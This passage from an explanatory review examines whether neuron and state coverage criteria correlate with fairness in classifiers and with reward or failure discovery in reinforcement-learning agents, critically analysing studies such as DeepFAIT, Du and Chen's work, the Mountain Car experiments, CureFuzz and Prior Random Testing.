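- The disparate impact remover, which edits the input features so that their distributions look alike in both groups, while keeping the order of people within each group.
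- ADF, which uses gradients to find inputs whose prediction changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. The researcher then retrains the model with these inputs.
- Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the main network's predictions and penalises the main network when the guesses are good.
- The prejudice remover, which adds a penalty to the training error when predictions depend statistically on the sensitive attribute.

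Only ADF resembles the retraining that researchers used for robustness.

### Weak correlations in small networks

Zheng and colleagues studied seven coverage criteria, six fairness measures, three fairness-testing techniques, five networks and nine datasets. Liu lists the criteria as NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC, LSA and DSA, and the fairness measures as the six in the table above. The networks were fully connected and very small, ranging from a single hidden layer of four neurons to five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons (124 in total).

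Liu's slides are a student's summary, and their arithmetic isn't always reliable. For an example in which 90 people receive 10,000 each and 10 people receive 100,000 each, the slides give a Theil index of 0.63, but the formula gives 0.57. For a more equal distribution, in which 80 people receive 15,000 each and 20 receive 50,000 each, the slides give 0.37, but the formula gives 0.16. Details that come only from the slides therefore deserve less trust than the findings in Zheng and colleagues' abstract.

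The main finding is that the correlation between coverage and fairness is limited. Liu reports that Zheng and colleagues used Kendall's tau and found no strong positive correlations and some weak negative ones. They conclude that increasing coverage "may even have a negative impact" on fairness and warn testers against blindly pursuing higher coverage.

The correlations do not fully support this warning, because they do not show whether retraining on inputs chosen for their coverage makes a model less fair. Their sign is also hard to interpret. For four of the six measures, a negative correlation with the raw score would mean that higher coverage went with fairer decisions, but Liu does not say whether Zheng and colleagues first reversed those scores.

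The small size of the networks may also have weakened the correlations. In a network with four hidden neurons, neuron coverage of the hidden layer can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Many test suites would have the same score, even if they differed in ways that mattered for fairness. Larger networks would allow finer distinctions, so the result may not carry over to them.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the size of the test suite and found that some coverage and fairness measures changed significantly. According to Liu, NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose as the suite grew, LSA and DSA fell, and most fairness measures barely changed. The fall in LSA and DSA is surprising if the figures are for surprise coverage, because adding inputs can't empty a bucket that is already filled. The figures may instead be averages over the inputs, which can fall as the suite grows.

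### What changed after mitigation

Liu reports that, after bias mitigation, the coverage criteria NC, NBC, SNAC, LSA and DSA rose significantly, KMNC fell, and TKNC went up and down.

Most of this pattern could have a single cause, a shift in test activations away from those in the reference data. Such a shift puts more activations outside the training-time ranges. It raises NBC, SNAC and surprise, and can lower KMNC, which counts only sections inside the ranges. The shift would occur if the researchers measured a debiased model's coverage against ranges recorded from the original model. It could also occur if the disparate impact remover edited the training data but not the test data. In either case, the change in coverage would not indicate how much fairer the model had become.

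Liu reports that correlations between coverage and fairness, whether positive or negative, also tended to be closer to zero in the debiased models than in the original models.

Successful mitigation could lower the correlations just by making the models' fairness scores more similar. Suppose SPD ranges from 0.02 to 0.30 across the original models but only from 0.01 to 0.05 after mitigation. The remaining differences may be no larger than the random variation between training runs, which would make any correlation harder to detect. A similar problem arose with LeNet-5 and natural images, where random test suites contained almost equal numbers of failures. The lower correlations therefore do not show that mitigation removed a real connection between coverage and fairness.

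In Liu's summary, group fairness measures correlated moderately with one another, as did individual fairness measures, but correlations between the two kinds were weak. A coverage criterion that tracked SPD, a group measure, could therefore fail to track consistency, an individual measure.

### Why coverage need not reflect fairness

Coverage usually grows as a tester adds inputs. A group difference is the gap between two averages, so extra inputs make the estimate more precise but don't steadily raise or lower it.

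The bank's model shows how this works. With 100 men and 100 women, the standard error of SPD is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.063

With 10,000 of each, it is 0.0063. The estimate settles near 0.2, while coverage keeps rising until it saturates. Suites of different sizes can therefore have very different coverage but almost the same measured fairness.

A more fundamental reason is that ordinary coverage calculations don't use the sensitive attribute. Suppose the bank's network does not receive gender as an input, and the tester calculates SPD from separate records. The network approves 140 of 200 applicants. If the records show that 80 of those approved are men and 60 are women, SPD is 0.2. If they instead show 70 men and 70 women, SPD is 0. The activations, and therefore every coverage score, are the same in both cases.

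Now suppose the network does receive gender, and one neuron in its last hidden layer responds only to women and lowers their scores. Setting that neuron's outgoing weight to zero would remove its effect on the decisions. But the neuron would still respond to women as before, so coverage of the hidden layers would not change.

MirrorFair, a bias mitigation method, trains a second network on a copy of the data with the sensitive attribute flipped, then combines the two networks' predictions. Liu reports that it reduced overall bias by 50%, compared with 45% and 41% for two competing methods. MirrorFair leaves the original network's weights and activations unchanged, so that network's coverage cannot reflect the improvement.

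Coverage and fairness may still correlate in a particular set of models, for instance because biased training data affects both. But there is no reason to expect the same correlation in every set of models, and researchers who want a more dependable correlation have to build the sensitive attribute into the coverage criterion.

### Measuring coverage with pairs of faces

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, took this approach with a tool called DeepFAIT. All four of its authors had also worked on Dong and colleagues' study of coverage and robustness. DeepFAIT works as follows:

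1. An image-generating network, CycleGAN, turns each face image x into a version x′ with a different gender or race.
2. The tester runs both images through the classifier. The pair is fair if they get the same label and unfair if they don't.
3. For each neuron, a significance test checks whether its output changes by different amounts in fair and unfair pairs. If so, the neuron counts as fairness-related.
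4. For each pair, the tester calculates how similar the outputs of the fairness-related neurons are for x and x′.
5. The tester divides the possible range of similarity into 1,000 bins. Coverage is the share of bins that at least one pair reaches.

Surprise coverage also counts filled bins, but it compares a test input with the training data, whereas DeepFAIT compares two versions of the same face.

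DeepFAIT uses three measures of similarity for a whole layer. The Tanimoto coefficient is the number of neurons active for both images divided by the number active for at least one. If x activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and x′ activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient is 2/4 = 0.5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of outputs, and Spearman correlation compares their rankings. Two further criteria, the neuron distances, compare a single neuron's outputs for the two images by their absolute difference or their ratio. Zhang and colleagues calculate these distances for the ten neurons in a layer that are most sensitive to the attribute.

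The significance test excludes few neurons. In the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 network, 3,272 of 4,096 neurons counted as fairness-related for gender and 3,471 for race. If none were related, about 205 would pass by chance at the 5% significance level. With so many image pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues note that only a small percentage of the neurons are strongly related to fairness.

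### Correlations of 0.85 and above

To get enough models to correlate coverage with fairness, Zhang and colleagues made 40 mutants of a VGG-16 network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, ten with each of four kinds of change to the weights or neurons. The mutants' accuracy ranged from 94.00% to 97.28%. Their fairness scores, the share of test pairs that kept the same label, ranged from 64.37% to 89.10%.

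The team then measured the last hidden layer's coverage on 10,000 randomly chosen fair pairs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. All three layer criteria had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.85 with the fairness score, while the two neuron distances had correlations of −0.69 and −0.90. A higher score means a fairer model, so the fairer mutants had higher coverage on the layer criteria and lower coverage on the neuron distances.

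These correlations are much stronger than any in Zheng and colleagues' study, but they come from only one network and one sensitive attribute. The 40 mutants all began with the same weights, so they provide less evidence than 40 separately trained networks would. They may also form four clusters, one for each kind of change. If one kind damaged the network more than another and changed both scores, the correlation could be high even if coverage and fairness were unrelated within each cluster.

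The criteria also partly measure the same thing as the fairness score, since both depend on how the network responds when a face's gender changes. Two images that produce identical activations in the last hidden layer must get the same label, because that layer feeds directly into the output layer.

Measuring coverage on only the fair pairs also links it to the fairness score. Suppose that in every mutant, the similarity of the two images' activations is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and the label changes whenever similarity is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, 87.5% of pairs are fair, and they cover 70% of the range from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, 62.5% are fair, and they cover 50%. Coverage is then always 0.8 times the fairness score, so it provides no additional information.

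Real mutants are unlikely to be this regular, but the same mechanism could produce much of the positive correlation. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that behaviour can differ more in a fairer model without changing the prediction. They suggest that the negative correlations arise because individual neurons differ less between the two images in a fair model. Both explanations may be right, but someone testing a different network could not be sure which effect would be stronger.

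A tester has to run all the pairs through the model to find out which are fair, and the share of fair pairs is already the fairness score. Calculating coverage afterwards takes extra work and measures fairness less directly.

Coverage also rises when a suite includes unfair pairs. For VGG-16 and gender, coverage based on cosine similarity was 61.0% with fair pairs alone, 78.6% when Zhang and colleagues added unfair pairs from the test data, and 87.1% when they instead added unfair pairs generated with gradients. They did not add an equal number of fair pairs for comparison, so part of the increase may be due to suite size. A high score could come from a fair model or from a suite with many unfair pairs.

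The definition of an unfair pair is debatable for this task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CycleGAN may alter the lighting or features that identify a person. A network that recognises celebrities might then assign a different name because the picture no longer looks like the same person. This would count as discrimination in the fairness score, although it arguably isn't.

To test whether coverage provides information about fairness beyond this overlap, researchers could measure coverage on one set of pairs, with the unfair pairs left in, and fairness on another set. They would also need many independently trained networks.

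### Choosing images for retraining

Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiment gives more direct evidence that fairness-specific criteria can be useful, because it includes random selection as a control. The experiment used a ResNet-50 age classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race. The team generated unfair images and selected 10% of them for retraining, either at random or evenly across the range of one similarity measure.

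Selecting examples by cosine similarity improved fairness by 5.15% for race and 4.08% for gender compared with random selection, averaged over five repeats. Spearman correlation also beat random selection, but the Tanimoto coefficient was worse than random selection by 1.16% for race and 1.73% for gender. Accuracy fell by at most 1.44%. Choosing varied examples may therefore make bias mitigation somewhat more effective if the similarity measure is suitable. This does not require coverage to correlate with the fairness of finished models.

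### How tuning and biased data change the relationship

Du and Chen studied test generators rather than comparing finished models. They measured fairness by the percentage of individual discriminatory instances (IDI), the share of generated inputs for which changing only the sensitive attribute changes the prediction. A higher percentage means the tests reveal more discrimination in the model.

They used 12 tabular datasets on subjects such as income, credit and crime, and three generators called Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG. NC, NBC, SNAC, LSA or DSA guided each search. Du and Chen varied three conditions, with ten settings for each:

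- hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate and the number of layers;
- selection bias, by changing how well each group was represented in the training data for a given outcome;
- label bias, by changing the proportion of favourable and unfavourable labels associated with the sensitive attribute.

Together with five coverage or surprise measures and an IDI result for each, this gave 10,800 cases. Du and Chen repeated each experiment 30 times.

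In preliminary tests, searches guided by these criteria found up to about 20% more fairness problems than searches guided directly by IDI. IDI only records whether an input is discriminatory, so it gives little indication that the search is getting close to a discriminatory input. Coverage and surprise provide more gradual feedback. A criterion can therefore help a generator find discrimination even if it is a poor measure of a model's fairness.

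When Du and Chen varied the hyperparameters, the correlation between the criteria and IDI was usually weak, except for LSA. When they varied the degree of selection or label bias, it was mostly moderate to strong. These correlations were generally positive for NC, LSA and DSA, and tended to be negative for NBC and SNAC.

The inventors of NBC and SNAC intended testers to seek higher coverage, but Du and Chen treated lower coverage as better. They therefore tried to minimise both criteria in their searches, and they converted the scores before calculating the correlations. If the conversion simply reversed the scores, the negative correlations mean that suites with higher NBC or SNAC contained more discriminatory inputs. Du and Chen advise testers to avoid these criteria when the data may be biased, but their results might instead be a reason to maximise them.

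The weak correlations under changing hyperparameters are easier to explain. The networks had between 2 and 10 layers, between 16 and 1,024 units and one of three activation functions. As with image classifiers, these differences can change coverage for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. When Du and Chen varied only the bias in the data, they kept the hyperparameters tuned for accuracy, which removed much of this variation.

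The stronger correlations may partly reflect differences between datasets, because each correlation pools results from all 12 datasets. If models trained on credit data had high coverage and many discriminatory inputs, and models trained on law-school data had low coverage and few discriminatory inputs, the pooled correlation would be positive even if the two measures were unrelated within each dataset. Separate correlations for each dataset and generator would show whether this happened.

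Biased training data makes the model less fair, which may also raise both coverage and IDI. A positive correlation would then help testers find discrimination, but it would also mean that models with higher coverage tended to be less fair. This could help reconcile Du and Chen's positive results with the weak negative correlations in Zheng and colleagues' study.

Du and Chen's comparisons with an ideal baseline, which had tuned hyperparameters and no data bias, suggest that coverage and discovered discrimination often move separately. The table shows how many of the 36 combinations of dataset and generator did better than the baseline:

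| Condition | Better coverage or surprise scores | More discrimination found |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 29 | 22 |
| Label bias | 33 | 23 |

With untuned hyperparameters, the coverage and surprise scores were worse in 29 of the 36 combinations, but the generators found more discrimination in 15. Changing the hyperparameter setting significantly changed the coverage or surprise scores in all but 3 of 180 comparisons, and IDI in all 180. A correlation measured on one well-tuned model with balanced data may therefore not hold for the model a company deploys.

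*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* presents PyFair, a more recent tool that explores a network's internal conditions to find unfair decisions. Concolic testing runs a program on a real input and records the conditions that determine its path. A solver can then look for an input that meets different conditions and takes another path. PyFair uses these conditions to generate inputs relevant to fairness, and is designed to find discrimination rather than to reach a high coverage score. Failing to find discrimination generally does not guarantee that a model is fair.

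## Coverage and the rewards of reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers compare coverage with the reward that a reinforcement-learning agent collects, because the agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the inputs it receives next. By contrast, a robustness test checks one label, and a test of individual fairness compares two decisions. For neuron coverage, the main evidence is a preliminary study of two small networks.

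### Agents, rewards and Q-networks

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment such as a game or a driving simulator. At each step of an episode, it observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The episode ends when the agent completes its task, fails or runs out of time, and the cumulative reward is the sum of the episode's rewards.

Accuracy is hard to define for an agent because several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and the effect of an action may appear only much later. In the Mountain Car task, for example, a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. A tester who counted every move away from the goal as an error would reject the best agents. Cumulative reward avoids this problem because it measures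 performance over the whole episode.

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, training moves the estimate towards

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in state s′)

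With r = −1, γ = 0.99 and a highest next Q-value of −20, the target is −1 − 19.8 = −20.8. If the network's estimate was −18, training lowers it.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. To discover better actions, it takes a random action with probability ε, which typically falls during training.

### Two networks on the Mountain Car task

In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) trained two open-source Q-networks to drive a car. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and 10 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

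Model A has four hidden layers, one of which only reshapes the output of the layer before it. It takes the states before and after an action as input. Model B has two hidden layers and takes a single state. Both have three output neurons, one for each action. Model A's original code gave no bonus for reaching the goal, and the car never learned to get there, so the team gave it Model B's reward rule.

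The team trained each model in five stages of 1,000 episodes. For every training episode in which the car reached the goal, they ran 20 test episodes. They measured neuron coverage (NC) for the whole network and layer coverage for each layer. (They abbreviate layer coverage as NLC, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' covariance-based criterion.) They also calculated cumulative coverage, which counts every neuron activated so far.

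| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Fall in cumulative coverage in testing | 45% | 30% |
| Number of test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes in which the car reached the goal | 42% | 77% |

Model A covered more neurons in training than the other model but succeeded much less often in testing, so high coverage does not guarantee a good network. Two models are too few to show a general tendency, because if their scores differ, the rankings by coverage and by success must be either the same or reversed. The models also differ in depth and input, either of which could affect coverage.

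The number of inputs may also explain part of the difference. Judging by the numbers of test episodes, Model A reached the goal in 1,863 of its 5,000 training episodes and Model B in 3,712. A failed episode always lasts 200 steps, so Model A's network probably processed more inputs in training, and more inputs can raise cumulative coverage but never lower it. In testing, Model B had twice as many episodes, and its coverage fell less.

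### Reward and coverage in each episode

Trujillo and colleagues then correlated coverage with cumulative reward across episodes, the last of the four designs described at the start.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, Pearson | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Whole network, Spearman | −0.07 | −0.56 |
| Individual layers, Pearson | −0.36 to 0.02 | −0.62 to −0.12 |
| Individual layers, Spearman | −0.38 to 0.06 | −0.65 to −0.04 |

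For Model B, episodes with higher coverage had clearly lower rewards, and this correlation was apparently strongest in the first layer. For Model A, coverage of the whole network was almost unrelated to reward. No layer of either model had a useful positive correlation.

This is surprising because the last layer's coverage seemed to follow the reward in the team's plots. The reward rule may explain the resemblance. With a cost of 1 per step, a bonus of 10 and a γ of 0.99, the correct Q-value along the best route is positive only in the last ten steps before the goal. The team does not report its activation threshold, but if it counted an output neuron as active when its value was above zero, a well-trained network's last layer would be mostly inactive until the car came close to the goal. With a bonus of 1,000, the Q-values along the route would all be positive, and the last layer could have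 full coverage even if the car drove the same way.

### Exploration and episode length

Trujillo and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to exploration. An agent that explores widely activates more neurons, but it also takes many actions that do not bring it closer to the goal, and each of these actions lowers its reward.

However, random exploration can explain only a small part of the result. The exploration rate ε started at 1 and fell by 0.05 after each episode to a minimum of 0.01, which it reached after 20 of the 1,000 episodes. Even if "decays 0.05" means a 5% cut each time, ε reached the minimum after about 90 episodes. From then on, a 200-step episode contained about two random actions on average.

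A poor policy could still make the car wander, but this effect is hard to separate from that of episode length. A failed episode earns −200, and one that reaches the goal at step t earns 11 − t, so reward is roughly the negative of the number of steps. A car that reaches the goal at step 100 earns −89, and its network has processed half as many inputs as in a failed episode.

This could make the negative correlation partly mechanical, depending on how the team calculated coverage for an episode. Their formula gives the coverage of a single step, but their plots show one value per episode, and they do not explain how they combined the steps. If they counted every neuron that was active at least once, longer episodes would tend to have higher coverage. For example, a neuron with an independent 1% chance of being active at each step would be covered in 87% of 200-step episodes but only 63% of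 100-step episodes. If the team averaged the coverage of the individual steps, length would have no such direct effect. They describe their non-cumulative measures as snapshots, which suggests an average or a single reading, so the mechanical explanation is possible but far from certain.

Shorter episodes could instead produce higher coverage. A car that rocks back and forth at the bottom of the valley for 200 steps passes through many similar states. A successful car reaches higher speeds and a wider range of positions, so the agent's network might activate more neurons in less time.

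Training time may also have contributed, because the network's weights kept changing while the team collected the data. For instance, coverage could have gradually fallen as the agent improved.

A cleaner experiment would freeze the trained network, start the car from many different positions and calculate coverage from the same number of steps in each episode. Two networks on one task are too few to show whether coverage can rank agents. That would require many separately trained networks and several tasks with different reward rules.

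### Coverage of the environment

Other researchers measure which situations the agent encounters instead of which neurons it activates. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed approximate pseudo-coverage. The tester uses t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar points close together, to map the states that the agent visited. The tester then divides the map into a grid:

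approximate pseudo-coverage = (grid cells with at least one state) / (all grid cells)

One weakness is that t-SNE does not preserve areas or large distances, so a cell can represent a large or small part of the real state space. This also makes the scores of two agents hard to compare unless the tester maps their states together.

With this kind of measure too, episode length alone could produce a positive correlation with reward in Cart Pole and a negative one in Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up. Longer episodes therefore bring more reward and more chances to visit new states, whereas in Mountain Car they bring less reward.

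Guo and colleagues describe six further criteria, which Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed in 2024. They are based on the ranges of states and actions that the agent explored in training:

- State boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the limits of the state space.
- k-multisection state coverage divides the state space into equal sections and gives the share that the tests reach, much as KMNC does for neuron outputs.
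- Action boundary coverage and k-multisection action coverage do the same for actions.
- State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the tests divided by the number of possible pairs.
- Optimized state coverage looks at single state variables, pairs or larger combinations, and gives the share of the resulting cells that the tests visit.

In Mountain Car, a tester could divide the position range of 1.8 into six sections and the velocity range of 0.14 into seven. Seven well-chosen states would cover all 13 sections but only 17% of the 42 combinations of position and velocity.

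Combining the 42 cells with the three actions gives 126 state-action pairs. An agent that always takes the same action within a cell can cover at most 42 of them, or 33%, however many tests it runs. An agent that acts at random could cover far more but would drive much worse. State-action coverage can therefore indicate how varied an agent's behaviour is, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent drives well.

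State coverage does have an advantage over neuron coverage. If two agents work in the same environment and the tester uses the same sections for both, their scores do not depend on the width or depth of their networks.

### Selecting tests for Super Mario Bros.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) compared tests selected from a model of the environment with the neuron activation those tests produced in an agent playing Super Mario Bros. The model, a Markov decision process, lists states and actions and gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. They learned it from data, used it to select test cases in several ways, and measured how efficiently each test suite found failures and how many neurons it activated.

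Intelligent selection found more failures, but it did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage. A tester who chose among these suites by neuron coverage could therefore miss the most useful one. The experiment used test suites for one agent, so it does not show whether agents with higher coverage play better.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses knowledge of the environment to guide test selection. It starts from a reference run and searches for boundary states, where some possible next states make failure unavoidable. In a platform game, a boundary state might be the last moment at which a jump can still clear a pit. Tests near these states check whether the agent avoids the fatal move.

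The method can also vary the actions just before a boundary state. For a game with |A| actions, it replaces each original test with |A|^k tests, one for each possible sequence of k actions. With three actions and k = 3, there are 27 tests per boundary state. The paper calls this way of generating tests action coverage, although it doesn't measure how many actions the agent has used.

### What newer methods measure

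Neuron coverage is still used in agent testing. A survey by Guo and colleagues lists 36 coverage-guided fuzzing tools, which search for failures by repeatedly altering inputs. Two are for reinforcement learning. GANC, from 2021, uses neuron coverage to guide a search for difficult driving images. DRLFuzz gives priority to inputs that add coverage and have led to low rewards. For neural controllers, the survey also describes criteria that check whether a neuron is active at least once during a period or throughout it.

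More recent methods mostly focus on the environment. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which needs no access to the agent's network. CureFuzz estimates how new a state is by training one small network to imitate another with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar states, so a large error indicates that the tests have reached a new one. CureFuzz also favours scenarios with low rewards and those where a small change greatly alters the outcome.

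He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier tools, MDPFuzz and G-Model, on five decision-making systems. They divided each state variable into bins and measured the share of the resulting cells that the tests reached. For the walking robot, they used the types of ground it encountered instead. The table gives coverage with five bins per variable and the average number of crashes found.

| System | Coverage: MDPFuzz | Coverage: G-Model | Coverage: CureFuzz | Crashes: MDPFuzz | Crashes: G-Model | Crashes: CureFuzz |
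|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (reinforcement learning) | 7.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| Driving (imitation learning) | 6.4% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3% | 6.7% | 11% | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Cooperative navigation | 0.034% | 0.021% | 0.059% | 52.4 | 185.4 | 85 |
| Walking robot | 0.065% | 0.011% | 0.42% | 126 | 281 | 658 |

CureFuzz had the highest coverage on all five systems and found the most crashes on four of them. But between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the tool with higher coverage found fewer crashes on four of the five systems, so state coverage does not reliably predict the number of failures. In cooperative navigation, where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, G-Model found many crashes in a small region near the edge of the map. The coverage ranking also depends on the number of bins, since G-Model overtakes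 MDPFuzz on the first driving system when ten bins are used.

MDPFuzz measures coverage through sequences of states. According to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), MDPFuzz uses statistical models called Gaussian mixtures to estimate whether a test's sequence resembles earlier ones. It keeps tests whose sequences appear new and tests that reveal a weakness. The study notes that these estimates require a lot of computation. This leaves less time to run tests.

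*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) introduces Prior Random Testing (PRT), a method that uses neither coverage nor rewards during testing. The tester first identifies the starting conditions that should make the task hardest. In Mountain Car, the car would start near the bottom of the valley with no speed. The tester runs tests around these conditions first, while also spreading tests across the rest of the input space.

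They compared PRT with random testing and four other methods, none of which uses neuron coverage. All the agents were well trained and failed in at most 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests, over 20 runs, that each method needed to find the first failure. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
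| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD (search for varied behaviour) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, every method except PRT needed more tests than random testing. Lin and colleagues explain that rewards give little guidance when an agent almost always succeeds. In Cart Pole, every successful test earns 500, so the reward does not show which tests came close to failure. In Mountain Car, a slow success earns less than a fast one and is closer to the 200-step limit, which may explain why MDPFuzz did so well there. But MDPFuzz and CureFuzz started with 2,000 successful random tests, which the figures apparently exclude. Including them would raise MDPFuzz's total on Mountain Car to about 2,100,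 roughly the same as random testing.

PRT has a different advantage, because the tester specifies where the task is hard. Specifying this is easy for a pole balanced on a cart but may be much harder for an agent that drives through a city.

*DreamTest* (2026) instead learns where failures are likely. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, and uses imagined episodes to estimate whether the agent will fail from a given starting configuration. It then searches for configurations with a high predicted risk. On three benchmarks, its best versions found more new failures on average than the other methods tested, and the failures were more varied.

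*DreamTest* also identifies two ways earlier evaluations could mislead. Testers often reuse failures recorded during training, although the finished agent may no longer fail in those situations. A search that starts from known failures may also find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the configurations with the final agent and counts only new failures. The study of the two Mountain Car networks has a related problem, because it combines data from an agent that was still changing.

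*DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) evaluates test suites for agents by the injected faults they detect, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did for Java programs. This measures fault detection directly, but the result depends on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones.

### Rare failures and average reward

These methods look for failures rather than predict an agent's average reward. Wan and colleagues (2024), who introduced DRLFuzz in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, note that an agent can fail in certain cases despite performing well on average. One cause is that the training environments may over-represent some conditions and leave out others.

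The Cart Pole agent that Lin and colleagues tested failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests. A success earns a reward of 500, so even if every failure earned nothing, the average would be 498.9, and fixing every failure would raise it by less than 0.3%. A coverage criterion could therefore help a tester find all 226 failures and still show no measurable correlation with average reward.

A low reward does not always indicate a failure either. He and colleagues count only crashes, such as collisions or falls, as failures. A driving agent that takes a long detour may earn little reward but cause no harm, while one that runs a red light may arrive sooner and earn more.
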